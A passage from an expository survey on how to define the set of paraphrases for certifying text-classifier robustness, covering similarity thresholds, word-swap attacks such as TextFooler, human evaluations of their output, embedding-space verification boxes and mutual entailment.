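| x₂ | 40° | 0.77 | No |
| x₃ | 60° | 0.50 | No |
| x₄ | 80° | 0.17 | No |
| x₅ | 100° | −0.17 | No |

A higher threshold only lengthens the chain. With ε at 0.98, each step can turn the vector by about 11.5 degrees, so eight steps can turn it more than 90 degrees. The threshold would define an equivalence relation if sentences fell into tight clusters with wide gaps between them, but near-synonyms differ in meaning by small degrees, so there is little reason to expect such gaps.

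This matters when a system has certificates for many inputs. A certificate for x₀ covers x₁ but not x₂, but certificates for all of x₀ to x₄ force the classifier to give all six sentences, x₀ to x₅, the same label. If x₀ calls for a warning and x₅ doesn't, a classifier that labels both correctly can't have all five certificates. The same is true of images, since a chain of tiny changes can turn any digit into any other. However, most images along that chain are blends that nobody would submit, while customers may send the sentences in between.

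An attack can also drift from the original text if it compares each change with the latest version instead. The published pseudocode for TextFooler does this, although Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original. The average similarity between the finished texts and the originals ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 across their experiments. The genetic attack, as its inventors describe it, can replace the same word more than once and measure the distance from the previous replacement.

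*TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, includes a copy of the genetic attack that also measures word distance from the latest version of the text, but prevents chains by forbidding a second change to the same word. According to Tonni and colleagues, a faster version of the attack by Jia and colleagues limits drift by choosing each word's possible replacements in advance. These remedies keep a single attack near its starting point, but they don't make the threshold transitive. Using the threshold to define a region of sentence-embedding space for a proof wouldn't make it transitive either.

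### Why opposites score high

Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. Both "safe" and "dangerous" fit the gap in "Is it ___ to take these painkillers with wine?", and both occur near words such as "drug", "dose" and "very". A program that learns an embedding from text gives words with similar neighbours vectors that are close together. It can learn from the neighbours of "safe" and "dangerous" that both words are about risk, but much less about which one means low risk, so their vectors tend to be close.

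TextFooler and the genetic attack both try to reduce this problem with "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted after ordinary training to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. This helps with the listed pairs, but many reversals of meaning don't involve dictionary antonyms. In a sample of TextFooler's output printed by Morris and colleagues, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals".

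Scoring the whole sentence might catch such reversals, but *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* points out that a single word affects the score less as the text gets longer. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT, it changed about 13 words on average in long film reviews, and the altered reviews had a mean similarity of 0.86. In short reviews, it changed only about three words, but the mean similarity was 0.65. The same ε is therefore much looser for long texts. In a customer's long message to the pharmacy, changing "I can't take aspirin" to "I can take aspirin" may barely affect the score, although it could reverse the correct advice.

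Jin and colleagues also found that similarity fell almost in a straight line as the share of changed words rose, with an R² of 0.94 for the classification tasks, where 1 would mean that one number predicts the other exactly. They concluded that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But if the two are this closely related, the similarity score adds little to a count of the changed words, and that count is the same whether a word is replaced with a synonym or an antonym.

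### Raising the threshold

Morris and colleagues investigated whether the two attacks meet their own constraints. In their framework, a successful attack must fool the model and also satisfy a set of yes-or-no constraints, which fall into four categories. An attack has to satisfy only the constraints that suit its purpose, so one that relies on typos can ignore grammar.

| Constraint | What it requires | Result for TextFooler |
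|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The change preserves the meaning. | Judges gave an average of 3.28 out of 5, where 4 means they agree that it does. |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors. | A grammar checker found more errors than in the original for 50% of the altered texts. |
| Overlap | The texts share most of their characters. | Not tested, since a program can easily measure it. |
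| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration. | Judges told altered from original texts with 69.2% accuracy. |

Ten people rated how well each altered text preserved the original meaning, using 100 texts from every combination of attack and dataset. The genetic attack averaged 2.70, worse than TextFooler. It added grammatical errors to 32% of texts, a lower rate than TextFooler's, and the two attacks together added them to 38%. Many of the added errors were ones that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". The checker found 20 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural in the original texts and 294 in the altered ones. Some changes also badly distorted the meaning, as when "surprisingly romantic ride" became "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

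The researchers then looked for thresholds that people would support. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. Next, they generated texts with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. This threshold is for a newer sentence encoder based on BERT, so it isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's ε. Finally, they added the grammar checker to the attack.

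| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Reviews of businesses | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on each dataset, including two inference datasets for which the researchers didn't collect ratings. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness therefore came from a loose definition of a valid change. The adjusted attack still succeeded in some cases, such as when it changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films…" and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive.

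The grammar checker contributed very little. Removing it raised the success rate on the short film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raised the rate to 28.7% and removing the word threshold raised it to 52.9%.

These thresholds are still weak support for a worst-case guarantee. A certificate covers every text in the set, but an average rating of 4 allows individual texts to score much lower. The judges also often disagreed. Even at the chosen threshold, the most popular of the five answers received an average of only 5.6 out of ten votes. The calibration tested the output of one word-swapping attack, so it doesn't show that other kinds of text scoring above 0.98 preserve the meaning.

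### When the similarity model is wrong

If an altered text passes the similarity test and changes the classifier's answer, either the similarity model or the classifier may be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* calls the text a first-order example if the similarity model is right and the classifier is wrong, and a second-order example if the similarity model accepts the text even though its meaning has changed. In the second case, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

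The paper finds second-order examples by attacking the similarity model directly. The program replaces at least three words with antonyms, uses a language model to reject words that don't fit, and searches for versions whose similarity score is still at least ε. One reviewer predicted that a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" but that "young science fiction fans" would hate it. The program changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old".

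The paper compares two similarity models, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors in context. For each value of ε, it counts how many first-order examples the model admits in an ordinary attack and how many second-order examples it admits in the antonym attack. It combines these counts into a score from 0 to 1, which is high if the model admits many first-order examples before it admits second-order ones. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. BERTScore scored lower in all nine comparisons, although it had done better on PAWS, the collection of reordered sentences from the previous section. Good performance on a fixed set of difficult pairs therefore does not guarantee good performance when a program searches for the model's mistakes.

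First-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones, so the paper infers that most examples found by attacks may be genuine. But one search used synonyms and the other antonyms, so their success rates don't show what share of an ordinary attack's output is invalid. The paper also assumes, without asking people, that swapping in three antonyms changes the meaning. This is usually safe, but antonyms can partly cancel out. For example, "pleases those who love pop songs" and "displeases those who hate pop songs" may well both be true of the same film.

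An attack also tends to select for the similarity model's mistakes. It keeps only texts that change the classifier's answer, and the surest way to change an accurate classifier's answer is to change the meaning. Such a text passes the filter if the similarity model fails to detect the change. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors of its own, so a larger share of the "successful" attacks will be errors of the similarity model. Using an entailment model as the filter instead would not remove the problem, because an attack could exploit that model's mistakes too.

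### Larger human studies

*Adversarial GLUE*, a set of test questions altered to fool language models (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), suggests that invalid texts are very common. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks and had five people label the results. Only about 10% of the generated texts kept their original label by at least four of the five votes. They describe the other 90% as changing the meaning or misleading the annotators. That figure may overstate the problem, because their automatic filters also removed texts for other reasons, such as failing to fool a second classifier. The surviving texts were still hard for the models of the time. One model's average score fell from 93.2 on the original tasks to 41.7 on these.

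Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they saw both versions, their average rating for how well the meaning survived was 2.11, where 2 means "somehow" and 4 means "yes".

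The attacks differed in how they failed:

| Attack | Source of new words | Correct label | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BERT-Attack | A language model fills the gap | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | A language model fills the gap | 55.4% | 50.6% |

A language model that fills a gap proposes words that fit there, and antonyms fit as well as synonyms do. This would explain why BAE's texts often stayed fluent but no longer matched their original label. An accuracy of 55.4% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

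The survey also casts doubt on grammar checks. Participants said that the attacks added errors to 40.6% of the texts, but the grammar checker used by Morris and colleagues found errors in only 17.7%. A text that passes this checker may therefore still contain errors that readers notice. Participants were also less likely to suspect that an altered text was artificial when they saw errors in it (44.6%) than when they saw none (73.0%). Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that perceived grammar is a poor guide to whether a text seems natural.

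Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate texts on a scale from 1, "very confident" that a person wrote the text unaided, to 5, "very confident" that a computer altered it. Original film reviews averaged 2.05, close to the 2.42 for altered ones. The ratings barely correlated with eleven automatic measures of similarity to the original, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.02. A similarity threshold therefore can't replace a test of whether readers will be suspicious.

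Suspicion is also hard to turn into a rule. Three people rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. Tonni and colleagues' best program for predicting the ratings reached a correlation of 0.52. They added it to TextFooler as an extra filter and tested 23 texts that it predicted to be less suspicious. Judges preferred 18 of these to the ordinary versions, so the filter helped, but an attack can exploit this model's mistakes too.

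### Newer models and the case for a strict threshold

The classifiers in these studies are several generations old. Most are versions of BERT, which Tonni and colleagues still used in 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's large language models. More recent measurements, such as those by Romanou and colleagues, cover ordinary variations in wording and format. They aren't comparable with TextFooler's results because TextFooler searches for the worst change it can find.

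Newer language models can also serve as judges, but their ratings may not measure what is intended. When Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how suspicious texts seemed, it was better at detecting altered texts than at predicting how suspicious people would find them. Some newer attacks still use similarity thresholds, including one from 2024, described by Tonni and colleagues, that sets them on scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Better models may produce fewer invalid texts and score texts more accurately, but the problem with transitivity would remain because it comes from the threshold.

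The best defence of thresholds is that people can calibrate them. The TextAttack documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends setting them by human evaluation. Morris and colleagues showed that this works fairly well for synonym swaps, raising the average rating from "not sure" to "agree". A strict threshold is a clear improvement for someone who wants to test a classifier without counting its correct answers as errors.

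A strict threshold also excludes good paraphrases. As with edit distance, if even one bad rewording scores higher than a good one, every threshold will accept a bad rewording or reject a good one.

From 9,595 reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts that fooled the classifier. When Morris and colleagues adjusted it to follow their stricter rules, it produced only 825 from the same reviews. But this drop doesn't show how many good paraphrases the rules excluded. To measure that, one would have to start with rewordings that people accept and count how many pass the rules.

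Some of the losses can be predicted without such a count. The part-of-speech check rules out replacing "safe" with "safely", which is part of the change from "Is it safe to take these painkillers?" to "Can I safely take these painkillers?" It also can't compare sentences whose words don't line up one for one, which excludes the verb-to-noun changes that Bhagat and Hovy's annotators always accepted. A grammar check would reject "is it ok 2 take these w wine", although a pharmacist would understand it at once. People who are worried or in pain may well write like this, and the certificate wouldn't cover their messages.

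## Learned paraphrase models and regions of embedding space

Researchers can train a model on examples of acceptable changes and let it define the perturbation set S(x). One way is to use a paraphrase generator, which can produce rewordings, whereas a similarity threshold can only accept or reject them. S(x) then contains everything the generator can output for x. Another way is to convert x and several rewordings to vectors and draw a region around them, so that S(x) contains every text whose vector lies in the region. Neither approach requires a definition of sameness of meaning, but the model's mistakes become part of the specification.

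### A generator as the definition

Wong and Kolter developed their method for changes that people can collect as data, such as the effect of different lighting on a photograph. They train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of original and altered images. Its encoder compresses the difference between the two images into a short list of numbers, the code z. Its decoder g is trained to reproduce the altered image from the original and the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution, so that common changes get codes near its centre.

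The perturbation set is every image that the decoder produces from a code within a radius ε:

S(x) = { g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This resembles the norm ball from the first section, but the limit applies to the code instead of the pixels. Switching on a lamp can change every pixel by a large amount and still have a small code.

Wong and Kolter use a deterministic property and a probabilistic property to measure how well such a set fits real altered images, and prove that sets built this way satisfy both. The deterministic property requires the set to contain a close approximation of a real altered image x̃. That is, some code z within the radius must satisfy

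‖g(x, z) − x̃‖ ≤ δ

for a small δ. The probabilistic property requires the model to give x̃ at least a certain likelihood, averaged over random codes within the radius. Their experiments covered lighting and common kinds of image corruption, not text.

Both properties are harder to use for paraphrases than for images. An image that differs very slightly from x̃ can replace it for most purposes, but changing three characters in a text can turn "wine" into "water". So for text, either δ has to be zero or the distance has to measure differences in meaning, and the model was supposed to make such a measure unnecessary.

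A question may have thousands of good rewordings, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If there are 10,000, their average probability is at most one in 10,000, so the required minimum likelihood has to be tiny. A generator that turned one code in a thousand into the question about water would score almost as well on likelihood, but that question would then belong to S(x), making the set over-inclusive. Both properties mainly test whether the set includes the changes that people collected, so they are better at detecting under-inclusion than over-inclusion.

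The training data for paraphrases is also less certain than the data for images. Two photographs of a room taken with only the lamp changed are known to show the same room, but annotators must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and they often disagree.

Even with a perfect generator, a verifier would have to prove that

f(g(x, z)) = f(x) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε,

which means following all the codes through both the decoder and the classifier. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifier can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The basic version of BERT has about 110 million, and current paraphrase generators have billions.

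Some generators use codes that people can read. Iyyer and colleagues built one in 2018 that takes a sentence and a grammatical template and tries to rewrite the sentence to fit the template. With a fixed list of templates, S(x) is a short list of sentences, which an engineer can test one by one. The template controls the grammar of the output but doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

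An ordinary language model has the opposite problem. It picks each word at random, and normally every word has a nonzero probability, so it could in principle output any text. S(x) would need a cut-off, such as a minimum probability. But the model may well give "Am I OK having one vino while on my pain pills?" a lower probability than a common question with a different meaning.

### Generators trained to expose failures

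Recent generators serve mainly to find failures. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, train a small language model to reword factual questions so that other models answer them wrongly. Their training has two stages:

1. The generator writes several rewordings of a question. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each one keeps the original meaning, and a rewording that fails this test earns no reward. The others earn more the more they differ from each other.
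2. A rewording now earns a reward only if it also causes a question-answering model to give a wrong answer to a question that it had answered correctly in the original wording.

The larger of Yu and colleagues' two generators made GPT-5 fail on 9.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly in one dataset. With five attempts per question, at least one caused a failure on 26.0% of the questions. For the small model that supplied feedback during training, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. They counted a failure only if the judge accepted the rewording as equivalent.

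The paraphrases behind these results are therefore the rewordings that the generator writes and DeepSeek-V3 accepts. On a different dataset, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the generator's rewordings after training, compared with 65% before. Its 96% acceptance rate for its own rewordings is weak evidence because the same model wrote and judged them. It accepted over 98% of the rewordings from two other small models, but mostly because they stayed close to the original text. Their average diversity scores were below 0.5, compared with 0.93 for the trained generator.

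Training the generator also favours rewordings whose change of meaning the judge misses, as happens with attacks filtered by a similarity model. Yu and colleagues report further analyses in which changes of meaning don't explain the failures. A skilled generator can therefore be a very useful test, and sampling from it can support a statistical estimate, but neither proves that a claim holds for every paraphrase.

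### Boxes around sentences

Casadio and colleagues make a proof possible by leaving the language model out of it. Their system consists of an encoder E, which converts a text to a vector, and a small classifier N, which assigns a label to the vector. They verify only N, as follows:

1. They take a question x and generate rewordings of it, by introducing typos, changing words or asking a language model to rephrase it.
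2. The encoder converts x and the rewordings to vectors. The classifier takes 30 numbers for each text.
3. For each of the 30 dimensions, they record the smallest and largest values among these vectors. Together, these limits define a box B(x), which they call a semantic subspace.
4. A verifier tries to prove that N gives the intended label to every vector in the box.

The box also defines a perturbation set for texts:

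S(x) = { x' : E(x') lies in B(x) }.

In an invented two-dimensional example of such a set, the first three questions determine a box from 0.2 to 0.6 in one dimension and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the other.

| Question | Vector | In the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine? | (0.20, 0.50) | Yes, used to draw it |
| Can I safely take these painkillers with a glass of wine? | (0.60, 0.40) | Yes, used to draw it |
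| Is it OK to have a glass of wine while taking these painkillers? | (0.40, 0.90) | Yes, used to draw it |
| Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of water? | (0.55, 0.85) | Yes |
| Am I OK having one vino while on my pain pills? | (0.70, 0.60) | No |

A proof that N outputs "warn" throughout this box covers the question about water, which changes the meaning, but not the one about vino, which preserves it.

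The question about water is in a corner of the box, away from the three sentences used to draw it. A triangle with its corners at those sentences would exclude the question. The equivalent shape in more dimensions is the convex hull, the smallest shape that contains the given points and every straight line between them. Casadio and colleagues would prefer to use the convex hull, but it takes too much computation in many dimensions. They instead rotate the data so that the boxes fit more tightly, but a box in 30 dimensions still has over a billion corners.

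### The embedding gap and the size of the region

Most vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and the encoder sometimes places sentences with different meanings close together. Both problems are part of the embedding gap. Nobody can convert the region back into a list of the sentences it contains. An engineer can only encode one sentence at a time and check whether its vector is inside.

Sentences are sparse in embedding space, which undermines the method used for images of drawing a small ball or cube around each example. In *ANTONIO*, a paper on the software behind this approach, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) call the result for text "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". A cube small enough to verify is unlikely to contain any sentence besides the original, so the proof adds little to measuring the classifier's accuracy.

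The later study measured this on two datasets. The first contains 6,800 questions to a chatbot, half of which ask, more or less clearly, whether it is a machine. Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer such questions truthfully. The second contains 2,917 questions, of which 1,417 are medical. The aim is to recognise the medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

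Casadio and colleagues call the share of regions that the verifier can prove "verifiability" and the share of newly generated rewordings that fall inside the regions "generalisability". The table gives both measures for a classifier without special training and a verifier called ERAN. The robot-identity data come first, followed by the medical data.

| Region | Regions proved | Rewordings inside |
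|---|---|---|
| Cube reaching 0.005 either side of each question | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube reaching 0.05 either side | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box around each question and its rewordings | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.00% / 0.00% | 50.91% / 37.13% |

The verifier can prove nearly all of the smallest cubes, but on the medical data they contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. The largest box contains the most rewordings but is impossible to verify. Boxes drawn around rewordings offer a better compromise than cubes, though on the medical data the benefit is mainly that the verifier can prove more of them.

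Programs made the rewordings in the last column by applying the same kinds of changes used to draw the boxes. Many were typos and word edits, and they didn't always preserve meaning. One edit turned "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?", which keeps the same label because the user is still asking about the chatbot's identity. The researchers left negation out of the medical data, where it would have changed "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee". The set's contents therefore depend on the task as well as the encoder.

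### Raising the verification rate

A verifier can prove more boxes if the classifier is trained with them in mind. During training, Casadio and colleagues searched each box for the vector that the classifier handled worst and adjusted the classifier to label it correctly. Adding the rewordings to the training data instead worked much less well, and on the medical data it made boxes drawn around typos harder to prove.

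The next table compares the best results after training with those of an ordinary classifier. The comparison uses Marabou, which, unlike ERAN, can in principle settle every case.

| What the region encloses | Robot identity, before → after | Medical, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cube reaching 0.05 either side | 1.79% → 18.46% | 37.96% → 62.57% |
| Copies with one letter repeated | 9.46% → 45.87% | 66.83% → 83.48% |
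| Typos, word edits and a chatbot's rewordings | 2.56% → 21.89% | 58.71% → 73.47% |

The highest rates, 45.87% and 83.48%, are for slight changes such as "Arre you a robot?" The boxes in the last row are closer to what a guarantee about paraphrase requires, because they include rewordings by Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023. The final figures in that row were obtained after a filter removed rewordings with low similarity scores. Without the filter, the trained classifier reached 15.92% and 70.61%.

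The verifier may fail to prove a box because it contains a vector that N labels wrongly but that no sentence produces, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that a user could fool the system. The embedding gap can therefore make a classifier seem less reliable than it is, as well as making a proof seem more useful than it is.

The boxes in the last row that the verifier could prove contained 21.65% of the rewordings in the robot-identity data and 70.6% of those in the medical data, almost the same as the shares of boxes proved. The likely reason is that the researchers tested the boxes mainly with the rewordings they had used to draw them, since the totals match. If so, the figures don't show how many new rewordings by real users would fall inside the boxes.

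Better verifiers will raise the rates further, but they won't change which sentences are in a box. On one set of medical boxes, with the same classifier, ERAN proved 57.36%, Marabou 82.24% and a newer verifier 88.41%. In 2024, the researchers contributed a set of such problems to an international competition for verifiers, the competition's first set on language.

### What people thought of the rewordings

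The quality of a box drawn around rewordings depends on the quality of the rewordings. To check them, Casadio and colleagues had two annotators judge 290 pairs of original and altered text. The annotators rated how similar the two versions were in meaning, how grammatical the altered one was, and whether it still had the correct label. The table gives the share of altered questions that each annotator said kept the label.

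| Source of the change | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot identity, typos and word edits | 88% | 85% |
| Robot identity, Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical, typos and word edits | 90% | 98% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

The annotators often disagreed about which questions had kept the label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.29 for labels and 0.43 for grammar, both of which the researchers call below satisfactory. Agreement on similarity of meaning was moderate. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to unclear instructions, as one annotator counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar and the other didn't. The percentages are rough because each dataset had only 50 Vicuna rewordings.

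Some of Vicuna's errors are easy to recognise. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" When a user asked where her period had gone, it wrote "I seem to have misplaced my period", which treats a worry about a missed period as a search for a lost object. Other errors are more subtle. "How long will I be contagious?" became "How many years will I be contagious?", which assumes the answer is in years. "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" became a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, instead of whether it is human.

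Current models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a low error rate matters because one bad rewording can stretch the whole box. On the robot-identity data, the annotators judged that 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rewordings had the wrong label. If a box encloses five rewordings and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 67% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher. The true chance may be lower, since errors probably cluster on questions that are hard to rephrase, and the similarity filter removes some of the bad rewordings.

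### How a verified box can contain the wrong sentences

To measure over-inclusion, Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the percentage of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. Let B₁ to B_n be boxes that should contain only questions of one class, and let V be the set of vectors for a collection of sentences from outside that class. Then

embedding error = (number of boxes B_i that contain a member of V) / n.

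The highest value they measured was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes, on the robot-identity data. They found no errors on the medical data. The sentences they found inside a box included the insults "You a chump" and "You a liar", which don't ask whether the chatbot is a machine. Another was the question about whether an emotional computer is "a machine or a person", discussed in an earlier section.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but isn't severe, and that one could in theory remove the few affected boxes. They also point to doubtful labels in the data. For example, the scrambled question "are robot you you a" is labeled as not asking about identity, although it could easily be a garbled version of one that does.

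There are three reasons to think the true error is higher. First, the number of errors varied with the classifier even for the same boxes, which suggests the researchers counted only boxes that the verifier had proved. About 744 boxes passed in the worst case, so 3 errors would be 0.4% of those. Second, V contains only questions that started in the wrong class and rewordings of them. If Vicuna rewords a question about identity so that it no longer asks about identity, the new question's vector is in the box by construction, but the definition doesn't count it. Third, the medical test used non-medical questions, which usually concern a completely different subject. Questions about wine and water would both count as medical, so the test couldn't detect a box that confused them.

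The proofs are still valid. The verifier proved that N gives the label "asks about identity" to every vector in the box. The encoder puts "You a liar" in the box, so N must give it that label too. The proof therefore guarantees that N mislabels the insult, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Retraining N to label the insult correctly would mean losing the proof for that box.

The researchers also shrink a large box until it excludes known sentences of the wrong class. To exclude each one, they move whichever side of the box loses the fewest good sentences, and only as far as needed. This can't remove sentences that nobody has thought of. It may also leave close variants of the excluded sentences inside, and if N labels those variants correctly, the verifier can never prove that N gives the whole box the same label.

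The harm an error does depends on how the classifier is used. Casadio and colleagues propose placing the small classifier in front of a large language model to send questions about identity or medicine to a tightly controlled system. In that setup, a needless "I am a chatbot" in reply to an insult does little harm. If the boxes instead marked messages as safe for the language model to answer, a dangerous message inside a box would be guaranteed to reach the model.

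### Text prompts as stand-ins for change

In 2026, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* applied a related idea to models that place images and text in the same embedding space. The method uses text prompts to define adjustable changes in properties such as shape, size and style, then calculates the range of each change over which the model's answer stays the same. It needs no new data for each kind of change.

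A simplified version shows how this can work without a search. Let v be the vector for a photo of a small dog, and let d be the difference between the vectors for "a large dog" and "a small dog". Adding t·d to v should then represent a dog that is larger by an extent t. Suppose the model's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "wolf" by

0.6 − 0.2t.

The answer remains "dog" as long as t is less than 3, and one line of algebra proves it.

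This range is easier to interpret than a 30-dimensional box because it has a label, such as "size". But the label comes from the prompts, and only the model connects those prompts to the image. An extent of 3 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of centimetres, and the shifted vector may not match any possible photograph. If the model associates "large dog" with farmyards, moving in that direction may change the background as well as the size.

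The idea is also difficult to transfer to paraphrase. Two prompts can define a direction for a property that varies, such as size or style. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning fixed while almost anything else about the wording changes. Pairs of prompts could define particular kinds of variation, like formal versus informal language, but the certificate would cover only the kinds that someone had named.

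### Robustness relative to the model

In Casadio and colleagues' method, the proved statement is

N(v) = c for every vector v in B(x),

where c is the intended label. The pharmacy wants a different statement, that its system outputs "warn" for every text that asks the same thing as x. To get from one to the other, it would also have to know that the encoder places every such text inside the box. To be sure that the proof doesn't force any mistakes, it would have to know that every text inside the box deserves a warning. Nobody has proved either claim for any of these boxes. The researchers estimated both from samples of generated text, and they doubt that a perfect encoder is possible, because they hold that no program can compute similarity of meaning in general.

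A proof about a generator has the same limitation. It would show that the classifier is robust relative to the generator, meaning that its answer stays the same for everything the generator outputs, but not that those outputs include every paraphrase and only paraphrases.

The certificate also depends on the choice of model. When Casadio and colleagues replaced their small encoder with larger ones based on GPT, the boxes around the same questions became at least 10⁵² times bigger by volume, and the best rate on the medical data fell from 73.47% to 24.92%. If the pharmacy updates its encoder, it has to draw and verify all its boxes again, even if its customers' questions haven't changed.

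When a message arrives, the pharmacy can check whether its vector is inside a verified box. If it is, the proof guarantees that the classifier will output "warn", but running the classifier would show the same thing. A proof is useful mainly for messages that haven't arrived yet, and because of the embedding gap, no one can list which of those the box contains.

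## Mutual entailment as a test of equivalence

A similarity threshold and a box in embedding space both define sameness of meaning by distance. Logic suggests a test without distances, in which two texts are equivalent if each follows from the other. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = { x' : x entails x', and x' entails x }.

This test, mutual entailment, rules out many of the bad rewordings from earlier sections. "My dog is sick" follows from "My chihuahua is sick", but not the other way round, so the two are not equivalent. "Safe with wine" and "dangerous with wine" may have similar vectors, but neither follows from the other. In harder cases, the result depends on what "follows from" means, and researchers use the phrase in two ways.

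### Strict and loose entailment

In the strict sense, x entails x' if x can't be true while x' is false. Two statements entail each other exactly when they are true in the same possible situations. This is an equivalence relation, so the last in a chain of permitted rewordings is still equivalent to the first, which a similarity threshold does not guarantee.

Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018) that strict entailment doesn't match what people mean when they say one text implies another. The statement that El Paso either is or isn't the Texan capital can't be false, so it follows from every text. A theorem likewise follows from its axioms even if nobody has proved it. All truths of logic and mathematics therefore entail each other, which was also the problem with Carnap's L-equivalence. In other cases strict entailment is too narrow. "There are Algerians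 in Paris" doesn't strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could one day belong to another country.

Datasets for natural language inference (NLI) use a looser notion of entailment. In the most widely cited definition, by Ido Dagan and colleagues, a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most probably true". This definition allows inferences that rely on background knowledge, such as where Paris is, and some implicatures. For example, readers infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died, although the sentence would also be true if everyone had survived.

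The two notions can disagree in either direction:

| Pair | Strict, both ways? | Loose, both ways? |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the passengers survived. / Most of the passengers survived, but not all. | No | Yes |
| Two and two make four. / A true theorem that takes years to prove. | Yes | No |
| He took paracetamol. / He took acetaminophen. | Yes, since both name the same drug | Only for readers who know both names |

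### Whether the looser notion can be defined

The subtitle of *Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005) is "Can it be Defined or Circumscribed?" Such inference is hard to define because readers draw conclusions by combining the meanings of words, assumptions about how cooperative people talk, and knowledge of the world. If any amount of knowledge counts, what a text entails depends on how much its reader knows.

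Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, took the open-ended view, describing the task as drawing conclusions from any text as a human would, with whatever common sense that requires. This is a reasonable goal for software that understands ordinary language, but a specification has to define which background knowledge is allowed. The question about acetaminophen belongs in the same set as the one about paracetamol if the "human" is a pharmacist, but perhaps not if the "human" is a customer, who may not know that both names refer to the same drug.

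Korman and colleagues try to repair Dagan's definition. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now", so they require the reader to infer H from the text itself. A reader of "All your base are belong to us" infers from the grammar that the author isn't a native speaker, so they count only inferences from the proposition the text expresses. In their final version, T entails H if a typical human reader would be justified in inferring H from the proposition T expresses.

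The word "justified" makes entailment depend on what readers ought to conclude instead of what they do conclude, so a poll of readers can't settle whether one text entails another. Korman and colleagues also conclude that entailment in this sense depends on context, that further information can cancel it, and that it isn't transitive. Their definition is a better guide for annotators than Dagan's, but it doesn't specify anything a verifier could compute. Entailment that a program can prove in a formal logic is different, and a later section covers it.

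### Entailment between answers

*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* defines paraphrase by the looser notion, which it calls "mutual implication". The task is to write pairs of sentences that imply each other but share little wording. A leading paraphrase detector did poorly on such pairs, which suggests that it had relied on shared words. The researchers then trained a generator to write more pairs, and detectors improved when trained on its output.

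The test is also part of semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about an answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it with this procedure:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Fewer than 20 answers are often enough.
2. An NLI model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each entails the other.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster C to get p(C), then calculates the entropy, −Σ p(C) log p(C).

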